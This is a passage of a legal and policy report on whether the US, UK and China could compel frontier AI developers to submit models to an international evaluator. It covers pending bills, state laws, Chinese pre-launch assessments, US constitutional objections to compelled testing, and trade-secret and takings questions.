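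The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would not help an evaluator, because a government can order a shutdown without having the power to test models.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. By 1 December they had at least a 259–173 majority in the incoming House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

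The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hoped that month for a November hearing and said the wider package of AI bills might reach the House floor in December. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

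Despite the larger majorities, President Trump could veto a bill. In September he suggested that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported the bill, it would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A testing duty might have a better chance as part of the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

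None of these bills appears to require a developer to submit a model to an international evaluator. If the United States joined a testing treaty, Congress would have to authorize an agency to demand access for treaty testing. It would also have to let foreign staff take part, arrange an exemption from export controls, and specify which results the agency could share. Adding these provisions to a domestic testing law would be simpler than passing a separate treaty statute, because the thresholds, penalties and domestic testers would already be in place. Either law would have to survive constitutional challenges from developers.

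### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, but these mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a model for the other two states, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims.

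New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois goes further with S.B. 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. The auditor may need to see much confidential material, but it works for the developer, and its audit doesn't give the state a copy of the model.

None of the three state laws appears to let an official order a developer to submit a model for government testing, so a state would have no model access to pass on to an evaluator abroad. State legislatures could add such a power, but states cannot make treaties under the US Constitution. A federal statute may also override parts of their laws. According to Trahan's office, the original FRONTIER Act would have moved frontier safety rules in all three states to the federal level. Her new version would override only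 state laws that are less strict.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models.

In the UK, the existing power closest to compulsory model testing probably belongs to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require some online services to run a test and let its officials watch the results remotely. A company that refuses can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Act covers services such as social media and search engines, including some chatbots. Ofcom can use the power only for its online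 safety work, so it could examine how a service handles illegal content but not whether an unreleased model could design a weapon.

Ofcom can share online safety information with foreign regulators that ministers have listed. Ministers would have to add an international evaluator to that list, and it may not count as a regulator. The AI Security Institute's agreements govern its access to models, so it would need the developer's consent to let an international team take part.

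The UK government has promised a frontier AI law since July 2024, when it included "requirements" on developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. No government bill imposing such requirements appears to have reached Parliament by early December 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a bill to create an AI Authority, but bills without government support rarely become law. In November 2025, the government proposed letting approved organisations test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. This would protect testers from prosecution for work that could otherwise be a crime, but it would not oblige developers to give them access to their models.

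Parliament could base a testing law on the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, but it would have to require developers to provide a working model, not just admit inspectors to a building. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it may keep model weights in other countries, and its parent company, Alphabet, is American. British ministers could give orders to DeepMind's directors, but they might still need American permission to move the weights.

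### China

China already requires many developers to submit their models to regulators under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the measures with six other bodies in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Officials interpret the phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

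The provider first tests its own model. Technical requirements published in February 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that threatens the political system to discrimination and commercial violations. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

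The provider then sends its assessment to the CAC's local office, along with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Officials put their own questions to the model before the service can launch. By spring 2025, more than 300 services had completed the process. It requires providers to submit their models to remote querying, and it is the most heavily used testing power of its kind in the three countries.

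Chinese regulators can also inspect a service after launch, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and supply technical help. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. Suspension may worry a company more than the modest fines that ministries can impose on their own authority.

China's tests are not designed to find the dangers that most concern other governments. A model that refuses to discuss a banned political event could pass even if it were very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The rules also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not cover the finished but unreleased model in the hypothetical. Beijing could still get access to such a model easily, because China's cybersecurity and intelligence laws require companies to help the security services.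 But these laws do not set up a testing programme, and another state could not easily tell whether officials had used them.

The Interim Measures do not provide for sharing a model with an international body. Officials and outside experts who take part in assessments must protect trade secrets and state secrets, and other Chinese secrecy laws could stop even a developer who wanted to give foreigners access. To carry out a testing treaty, China would need rules that covered unreleased models, required tests for dangerous abilities and allowed foreign evaluators to take part. The ministries could amend the Interim Measures themselves, but heavier penalties would require a regulation from the State Council (China's cabinet) or a law from the national legislature.

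Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The evaluator in N could download such a model and test it on its own computers, even with the safeguards removed, without permission from Beijing or the developer. But the model would already be public by then, so a treaty that aimed to find dangers before release would still need the power to compel developers to submit models.

### The answers by country

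| | Can it order submission to its own testers? | Can it pass access to an international body? | What would it need to enact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, current law | No general power; section 705 probably reaches documents and test results | With the developer's consent; for confidential section 705 information, also after a presidential finding | A duty to submit released and unreleased models, with treaty testing as a stated purpose |
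| United States, if the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced | Not to government testers; the largest developers would have to admit licensed private assessors | Possibly, if the evaluator obtained a licence or a subcontract and a developer accepted it | Permission to report full results to the treaty body, and an export exemption |
| United Kingdom | No, apart from Ofcom's tests of online services | With the developer's consent | An act letting ministers order access to a model for international testers |
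| China | Yes, for most generative AI services before public launch; for other models, only through broad security laws | The generative AI rules provide no route | Rules covering unreleased models and dangerous abilities, and permission for foreign evaluators to take part |

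## Constitutional limits on compelled testing in the United States

Suppose state A is the United States and Congress has passed a statute requiring frontier developers to submit their models to the international evaluator in N. A developer could ask a federal judge to hold the statute unconstitutional. The treaty would not exempt the statute from constitutional review, because the government cannot use an international agreement to escape the Constitution's limits (*Reid v. Covert*, 1957, lead opinion).

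A developer would mainly argue that compelled testing is an unreasonable search, that it violates freedom of speech, and that foreign officials may not exercise power over Americans. It could also cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) to claim that the government was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. It could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, because corporations do not have it.

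### Searches of business premises

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. A developer would argue that the amendment protects businesses as well as homes, that examining a model closed to the public is a search, and that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, with few exceptions. The developer would also argue that no judge could issue a warrant for a routine test, because such a test starts without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

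That conclusion is wrong under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none.

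The Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, but the warrant it required is easy to get. The government doesn't need evidence of a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and the desired frequency of inspections. A judge can grant the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. The dissenters objected that the Constitution permits no warrant without probable cause, and would have allowed routine inspections without a warrant.

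A computing threshold would meet this standard easily, because it leaves officials no choice about whom to test. The 1998 chemical weapons statute already uses this kind of warrant.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

In *Barlow's* the Court accepted that inspectors may enter some closely regulated businesses, such as liquor and gun dealers, without a warrant, because anyone who joins such a trade knows to expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) it applied this exception to a Brooklyn junkyard that police had searched for stolen car parts. The decision set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need warrantless inspections to make the regulation work, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of inspections and limiting what inspectors may do.

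In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. It said it had recognised only four such industries, which the EFF, a digital rights group, lists as alcohol, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no comparable risk to the public and partly because most hotel rules also apply to many other businesses.

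Frontier AI has a better claim than hotels to be treated as a closely regulated industry, which the government can inspect without a warrant. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is more dangerous than a junkyard, and the industry's youth would not rule out this treatment. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pervasiveness and regularity of federal regulation matter more than its age. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that inspectors might need to enter without a warrant.

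Federal law currently imposes almost no duties on AI developers as such, and one testing statute would hardly amount to pervasive regulation, though a full licensing system might. Even then, under *Dewey*, warrantless inspections may be unconstitutional if they are too random or unpredictable for the owner to expect them, or if Congress sets no rules for the inspectors. Because an administrative warrant places so little burden on the government, Congress would take an unnecessary risk by relying on the warrant exception for pervasively regulated industries.

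### Review before a penalty

*Patel* also held that a business can insist on a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an official demand for its records before it risks punishment for refusing. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave owners no chance for such a review.

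The government can satisfy the precompliance review requirement quite easily. Review is required only if the owner objects, and officers can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand from an agency, without probable cause. They may also hold the records until the dispute ends if they reasonably suspect tampering, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* interprets the Supreme Court's decision as covering most government inspection programmes.

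If a testing statute has no review clause, a court could strike it down for every developer, not only the one that sued, because the Supreme Court invalidated the Los Angeles rule as written without considering how police had used it. Fines should also start only after a judge has upheld the order. If a fine of $1 million a day starts as soon as a developer refuses, the developer must risk those fines to seek review.

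### Applying the search rules to each form of submission

On-site testing most resembles the inspection in *Barlow's*, since the evaluator's staff enter a building. The government would ask for consent and get an administrative warrant if the developer refused. The warrant would have to specify which model, machines and records the testers may examine, and the developer could easily object to a vague one. In *Barlow's* the Court rejected the safety agency's claim that inspectors could, without a warrant, read any records directly related to an inspection, and it called for particular care over documents.

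A developer that voluntarily admits outside evaluators would probably keep its right to insist on a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.*, the Supreme Court held that a business owner did not open his workplace to warrantless government inspection by having employees there.

Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if it is relevant to a lawful purpose, specific, and not unreasonably burdensome. A model's weights are easy to specify and copy, so a dispute over a subpoena for them would be about relevance and burden. The developer would argue that the evaluator needs only the model's answers, and that a single theft of the weights from the evaluator could ruin the company. The government would reply that some tests, such as a search for backdoors, require full access. A judge would probably ask whether the evaluator could run those tests on the developer's own machines, and the government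 would have to explain why not. The government might win, but a demand for weights would take longer to litigate than other testing demands.

Whether testing through a remote interface is a search depends on whether the public has the same access to the model. The Court said in *Barlow's* that an inspector may observe without a warrant whatever the public can observe. If any customer can query a model, the evaluator's queries are probably not a search. If the developer hasn't released the model, or has to supply a version without safeguards, the evaluator would see something the public cannot, and the developer could demand review under *Patel*.

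Section 705 of the Defense Production Act and an agency's ordinary subpoena power are both weak bases for compelling developers to give an evaluator access to their models, so Congress should expressly require developers to provide it. Congress should also limit how long the access lasts, because an indefinitely open connection would start to look like continuous surveillance of the company.

### Weights, code and outputs as speech

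The developer's free-speech argument is that software is a form of expression, and a language model is software that produces language. On this view, a law that requires the company to hand over the model, or to let an outside evaluator question it, interferes with speech, and a court should strike the law down unless it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but probably does not protect model weights. Engineers write algorithms as readable text, teach them and discuss them. Weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person. The paper is mainly about licences to release models, but its analysis also applies to testing. Scher works at MIRI, which supports strict limits on AI.

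Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged licensing rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated his source code, the version that people can read, as speech. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version that runs on a computer, which they say the court declined to protect. The case is fairly thin support for their argument because the dispute was about source code, so the court didn't have to decide about object code, and its opinion isn't binding precedent.

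Mark and Scher also describe critics' argument that a language model's function cannot be regulated separately from its expression, because its function is to produce expression. In a skyscraper, by contrast, the law can regulate the functional lift shafts separately from the expressive decoration. The developer could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A company that trains its model to follow a written statement of values could argue that the weights implement its editorial choices.

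According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), a federal judge refused in August 2026 to block the law, holding that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. The ruling gives the government some support for compelled testing, though its reasoning applies better to a model that mostly reflects what its users ask for than to one that the developer has trained to hold particular views.

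Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's text output as the speech of the person using the model, but probably not to treat the model itself as a speaker. In a compelled test, the users are the evaluator's staff, who write the prompts and read the answers. The developer and its customers remain free to say whatever they like.

Even if a court decides that weights and outputs are speech, the government has a good argument that examining speech is different from restricting it. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs, though it told judges to be especially careful with such warrants. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it held that Congress could make universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers. Nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for those of the universities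 hosting them, or a model's answers in a secure test for the developer's official position.

### Altered models, secrecy and the right to release

A testing statute would face a stronger free-speech objection if it required developers to build a version of a model without safeguards. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that code is speech and that the order compelled it to speak. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before a court ruled on that argument. Congress could avoid the question by requiring developers to keep and submit a copy of each model from before its safety training, so that they would not have to write anything new.

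A ban on discussing the test could also raise a First Amendment problem. If some of the evaluator's questions drew on secret information about weapons, the government might want to stop the developer from publishing them. Courts presume that orders forbidding publication are unconstitutional. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Letting the evaluator keep its questions out of the developer's logs would be simpler than a ban.

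The most important addition to a testing requirement would be a rule that a model must pass before the developer may release it. Mark and Scher call this kind of licensing an administrative prior restraint. Courts can uphold such a restraint if the statute sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, provides for judicial review and makes the government justify any refusal. A court might also treat the tests as content regulation because they evaluate the model's output. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

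Mark and Scher think it could succeed. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. They expect judges to find the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons easier to compare with that case than the danger of losing control of an AI system.

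Critics reply that a required pass mark would affect more than dangerous answers, because developers would train their models to pass, and that training can change how a model responds on unrelated subjects. This is a reasonable objection to a licence but a weak one to a test that does not affect release. Congress should therefore put the duty to submit a model and any power to block its release in separate sections, so that the testing duty can survive if a court strikes down the licence.

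### Compelled statements about a model

A duty to report test results is more open to challenge than a duty to allow testing, because the company itself has to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use for such duties. Strict scrutiny, the default, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer whose advertisements left out costs that clients might have to pay. This standard allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements that are not unduly burdensome.

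| Case | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *NIFLA v. Becerra* (Supreme Court, 2018) | Crisis pregnancy centres had to make disclosures about their services | Blocked; *Zauderer* did not apply because abortion is controversial |
| Cell phone warnings (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Shops had to warn that a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | Upheld under *Zauderer* |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Social media companies had to report on moderation of categories such as hate speech and misinformation | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
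| Children's online safety (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Online services had to assess and report the risks they pose to children | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| *X.AI v. Bonta* (trial court, 2026) | AI developers must publish a summary of their training data | In force during the appeal; judge applied *Central Hudson* |

Sokhansanj and Arnold see signs that courts are tougher on laws that make a company criticise its own product or adopt the government's view of a disputed subject than on laws that require it to explain how the product works. They advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments. A duty to report how much computing power went into a model would fit this advice. A duty to assess how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would require a judgment, much like the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked. California pointed out that those reports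 would stay confidential, but the court still applied the First Amendment.

xAI's challenge to California's training data disclosure law is the closest any court has come to these questions with an AI developer. The law lists twelve topics that a summary of training data must cover, including the data's sources and copyright status. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if it could show that the law demands more than consumers need.

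xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law (*Knight Institute's xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At a Ninth Circuit hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

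A victory for California would give only limited support to an international testing statute. The California law requires developers to provide summaries but does not require them to disclose their weights, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). Bernal's reasoning also depends on consumers reading the information. Consumers would not see a confidential report to an evaluator in N, so the government would struggle to describe it as commercial speech. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to write the report itself. The developer would supply only the facts needed to run the test, such as the model's version and the fingerprint of its weights.

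### Power for foreign officials

The developer's last objection is that an international evaluator's staff could not constitutionally order the testing. An official who can force an American company to submit its model, and have it punished for refusing, exercises the power of the United States government. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution requires. An international body would appoint the evaluator's staff, and the President could not dismiss them. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar argument against chemical weapons inspectors in 1998.

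One reply is that international officials act under a treaty and hold no American office. Some practice supports this. Since 1989, panels that include foreign experts have been able to review American anti-dumping duties in place of federal courts. But the courts have never clearly approved the arrangement, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to it in 1997 without deciding whether it was constitutional. The same court's later ruling on methyl bromide suggests that judges would be wary of letting a treaty body make rules for American companies, and they would probably be more wary of letting it issue orders to a single company.

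The usual answer is to have a federal agency issue the order, as the national authority does in the hypothetical. The evaluator's staff then run the test and report the results, and doing technical work for the government does not make someone an officer of the United States. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) supports this arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to help calculate what telephone companies owe to a subsidy fund. The Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the argument that the FCC had given away government power, because the company only advises and the FCC decides.

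The agency must make a real decision, however, so it could refuse to issue the order. Congress can limit this problem by providing that the agency "shall" issue the order once it finds that the treaty is in force, the model is above the threshold, and the evaluator has made its request in the proper form. Since at least *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court has accepted laws that depend on an official's finding of fact. An agency with only these facts to check could not easily refuse for political reasons, and a court could order it to act if it did.

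The Fourth Amendment would apply to the evaluator's staff even if they were foreign. They would be testing on the federal government's orders, so the limits in the order or warrant would bind them too.

### The safest form of submission and the statute behind it

Remote querying under a federal agency's order is the form of submission least vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because nobody enters a building, the weights stay where they are, and the developer makes no statement. On-site testing with an administrative warrant is only slightly more vulnerable. Transferring the weights is the most vulnerable, because the government would have to show that no lesser measure would be enough.

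A statute that allowed only remote querying would miss some of the dangers that worry B. Congress could therefore authorise all three forms and require the government to justify the more intrusive ones. The statute should:

- name the federal agency that issues orders, and list the facts it must find before it does;
- cover unreleased models and state that testing for the treaty is one of its purposes, since a court may read vague language narrowly, as it did in *Bond*;
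- require each order to identify the model, the form of submission, the records that testers may see and the date when access ends;
- give the developer a short period, perhaps seven days, to object before a judge, and start any fines only after the judge has ruled;
- make the developer preserve the model and record its fingerprint while the judge decides;
- provide for administrative warrants for on-site testing, without notice where the agency suspects that the developer would switch models;
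- allow a copy of the weights to leave the developer only if a judge agrees that remote and on-site testing could not answer the evaluator's question.

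## Trade secrets and the protection of submitted models

Even when a court upholds an order to submit a model, the developer can lose valuable information by complying. The weights are the obvious loss, but training methods may be worth more in the long run, because a good method still helps build new models after a better model has made the current weights less valuable. A test can also reveal what an unreleased model can do, from which competitors can learn what is achievable. Testers also often find prompts that criminals could use to get around a model's safeguards.

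| Form of submission | Weights | Training methods | Unreleased capabilities | Ways round safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote querying | Stay with the developer | Mostly hidden | Exposed | Exposed if testers find them |
| On-site testing | Within reach, but harder to copy | Exposed if testers see code, records or staff at work | Exposed | Exposed if testers find them |
| Transfer of weights | Copied in full | Partly exposed, since the files show the model's structure | Exposed, with no time limit | Exposed, and testers can search for them in private |

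A competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers, but that generally takes far more answers than a safety test produces.

### Why trade-secret law rarely blocks an order

Trade-secret law mainly protects companies against theft and breach of confidence, and disclosure under a legal order is neither. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive covers information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Article 1(2)(b) leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. Article 3(2) makes a disclosure lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it.

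The AI Act follows the same approach. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) concludes that the Act's confidentiality rules restrict what authorities may pass on but do not cancel a company's duty to disclose. The paper is mainly about the public summaries of training data, but its argument is stronger for model testing, where the information goes only to the Commission and its experts.

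Both provisions of the directive refer to EU or national law, so in an EU country that needs legislation to give treaties domestic effect, a treaty that only the national government had ratified would not make disclosure to an international evaluator lawful. The implementing statute should therefore require developers to give access to the evaluator as well as to the national authority.

Not all of a developer's secrets qualify for protection. Margoni and King doubt that huge collections of text from the public web are trade secrets, although the method of choosing the sources might be. Secret model weights seem to meet all three tests in the directive's definition. Margoni and King also cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin's view that trade-secret law presupposes information that is structured, identifiable and human-generated. Someone could use that view to argue that the law excludes weights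 because a computer generates them, but the directive's definition contains no such condition. A prompt that the evaluator's own staff discovered is a harder case because the developer never held that secret, so a testing statute should protect such findings expressly.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, doesn't prohibit governments from requiring developers to submit models. Article 39 requires members to let companies stop others from obtaining their secrets by dishonest commercial practices, and testing under a statute is not such a practice. Under Article 39(3), a country that makes companies submit undisclosed test data before it approves certain new medicines or farm chemicals must protect the data against unfair commercial use. That provision doesn't mention software, so developers could cite it only as an analogy.

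In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 exempts lawful activity by federal and state government bodies, but an international evaluator is neither. The evaluator would still have a good defence because it would have obtained the model lawfully, but Congress could remove any doubt by extending the exemption to it.

In practice, companies can still use secrecy to slow regulators down. A critic on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies can claim trade-secret protection under the AI Act with little evidence, while regulators face a high threshold. The EU's Court of Justice made this tactic harder in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025). An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check, and the credit company cited trade secrets when asked to explain the result. The court held that the company had to show the disputed information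 to the authority or court, which would then weigh the interests on both sides. The case concerned data protection, but Margoni and King think AI developers should likewise have to prove their claims to an independent authority.

### What the recipient must do

Trade-secret law has more effect after the authority has received the model than before. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect business secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

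The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to respect the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after their work ends. It also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose security measures are inadequate.

CCIA Europe had asked for more protection, pointing out that the draft did not stop one expert from testing the models of several competitors, who might then learn each other's secrets through the expert. The adopted text does not ban this either. An international evaluator would exist to test every developer's models, so it could not accept such a ban. It could assign separate teams to competing developers, but few people have the necessary skills.

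If the Commission's staff leaked a model, the developer could sue the EU for damages, though it could not count on winning. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, a former Hoffmann-La Roche executive who had secretly reported his employer's practices. The Commission had handed over documents that helped the company identify him, and had failed to warn him that he might be arrested if he returned to Switzerland.

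The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. An offender faces up to one year in prison and loses the job. The Act would give limited protection to a developer that submits a model to an international evaluator, because it doesn't apply to disclosures that another law authorises and was not written for an international body's staff.

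### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The main case applying this rule to trade secrets is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to win approval for its pesticides. It sued because the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use the data when considering competitors' applications and to release some of it to the public.

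In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. Its value lies in keeping others out, so the owner loses that property once the government publishes the secret or lets a competitor use it. Whether the government had to pay Monsanto then depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted its data to the Environmental Protection Agency.

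Between October 1972 and September 1978, the government promised in the pesticide statute not to publish data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, or use it for competitors without permission. If the EPA later broke that promise, it would be taking Monsanto's property unless the statute's arbitration scheme paid the company adequately. From October 1978, companies could see in the amended statute how the EPA could use and disclose their data, so Monsanto had little basis for objecting to those uses after choosing to submit.

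Before October 1972, the statute did not specify whether this data was confidential. The majority found no taking for those years because the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality without an express promise. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that a criminal ban on disclosure gave companies at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the vaguer promise Congress made in 1972. Since her view lost, a developer should want the testing statute itself to promise secrecy.

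Under this reasoning, a confidential test would rarely be a taking, because the developer keeps its secret and nobody has used it to compete. A taking becomes more likely if the evaluator passes information to B or to another company. If the statute listed the permitted disclosures before the developer submitted its model, the government would have a good argument that it owed nothing for them. If Congress promised full secrecy and later allowed sharing, the government would probably have to pay for the models it had already received.

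The same point applies to MIRI's draft treaty, whose Article XIII would let the agency's head disclose detailed information to states or the public when this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An American statute that repeated the clause would put developers on notice, but they might reasonably object that the exception is too broad for them to know what to expect.

Notice may also count for less when submission is compulsory. The Court described Monsanto's submissions as voluntary because the company gave up some secrecy in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that must submit a model it never intends to sell gets nothing in exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a government benefit. In *Philip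 Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists, even though the companies had notice that the state could publish them.

A developer could rarely use these arguments to stop a test, though. In *Monsanto* the Court held that a company cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The Tucker Act allows such suits by letting people bring constitutional money claims against the federal government. So the arguments are mostly about compensation. They would matter more if the evaluator took a copy of the weights, because the loss could be too large for Congress to want to insure.

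The pesticide statute at issue in *Monsanto* is also a useful precedent for limiting who sees a secret. It barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Congress could similarly forbid the evaluator to share information with any company that trains frontier models, including state-owned companies.

### Entry to the premises

On-site testing raises a different takings question because it involves physical entry. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), farm owners challenged a California rule that let union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the rule was a taking even though each visit was short. The dissenters worried that the same reasoning would apply to inspections of many kinds, from food products to preschools.

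The majority answered with several exceptions, which the law firm Snell & Wilmer lists. The exception most important for testing lets the government demand access in return for a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration. According to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog, the majority said that health and safety inspections would therefore generally not be takings. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as also allowing compulsory access to avoid a risk to the public.

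A safety test of a frontier model seems to fit the public-risk exception, but the government's position would be stronger if developers needed a federal licence or registration. The condition must also relate to the risk and be roughly proportionate to it. Ten days of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would probably meet both requirements, but a permanent office for the evaluator's staff in the developer's building would be harder to defend.

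The 1998 chemical weapons statute forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention in order to get a federal contract or benefit. If Congress copied that section into a testing statute, the government could not make developers waive their takings claims to get a federal contract. It might still argue that inspections under a licence are not a taking, so the developer has no claim to waive.

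*Cedar Point* has less bearing on remote querying, because nobody enters the property. The government would still use the developer's computers, so the statute could avoid a dispute by requiring payment for the computing time at market rates.

### Claims by foreign owners

Foreign owners may have a separate remedy under investment treaties, which often let a foreign investor bring arbitration against the state where it has invested without going through that state's courts. The investor can claim compensation if the state expropriates its property or treats the investor unfairly, and many of these treaties count know-how as an investment. An American developer could not bring such a claim against the United States, but a foreign shareholder might if its own country had a suitable treaty with the United States.

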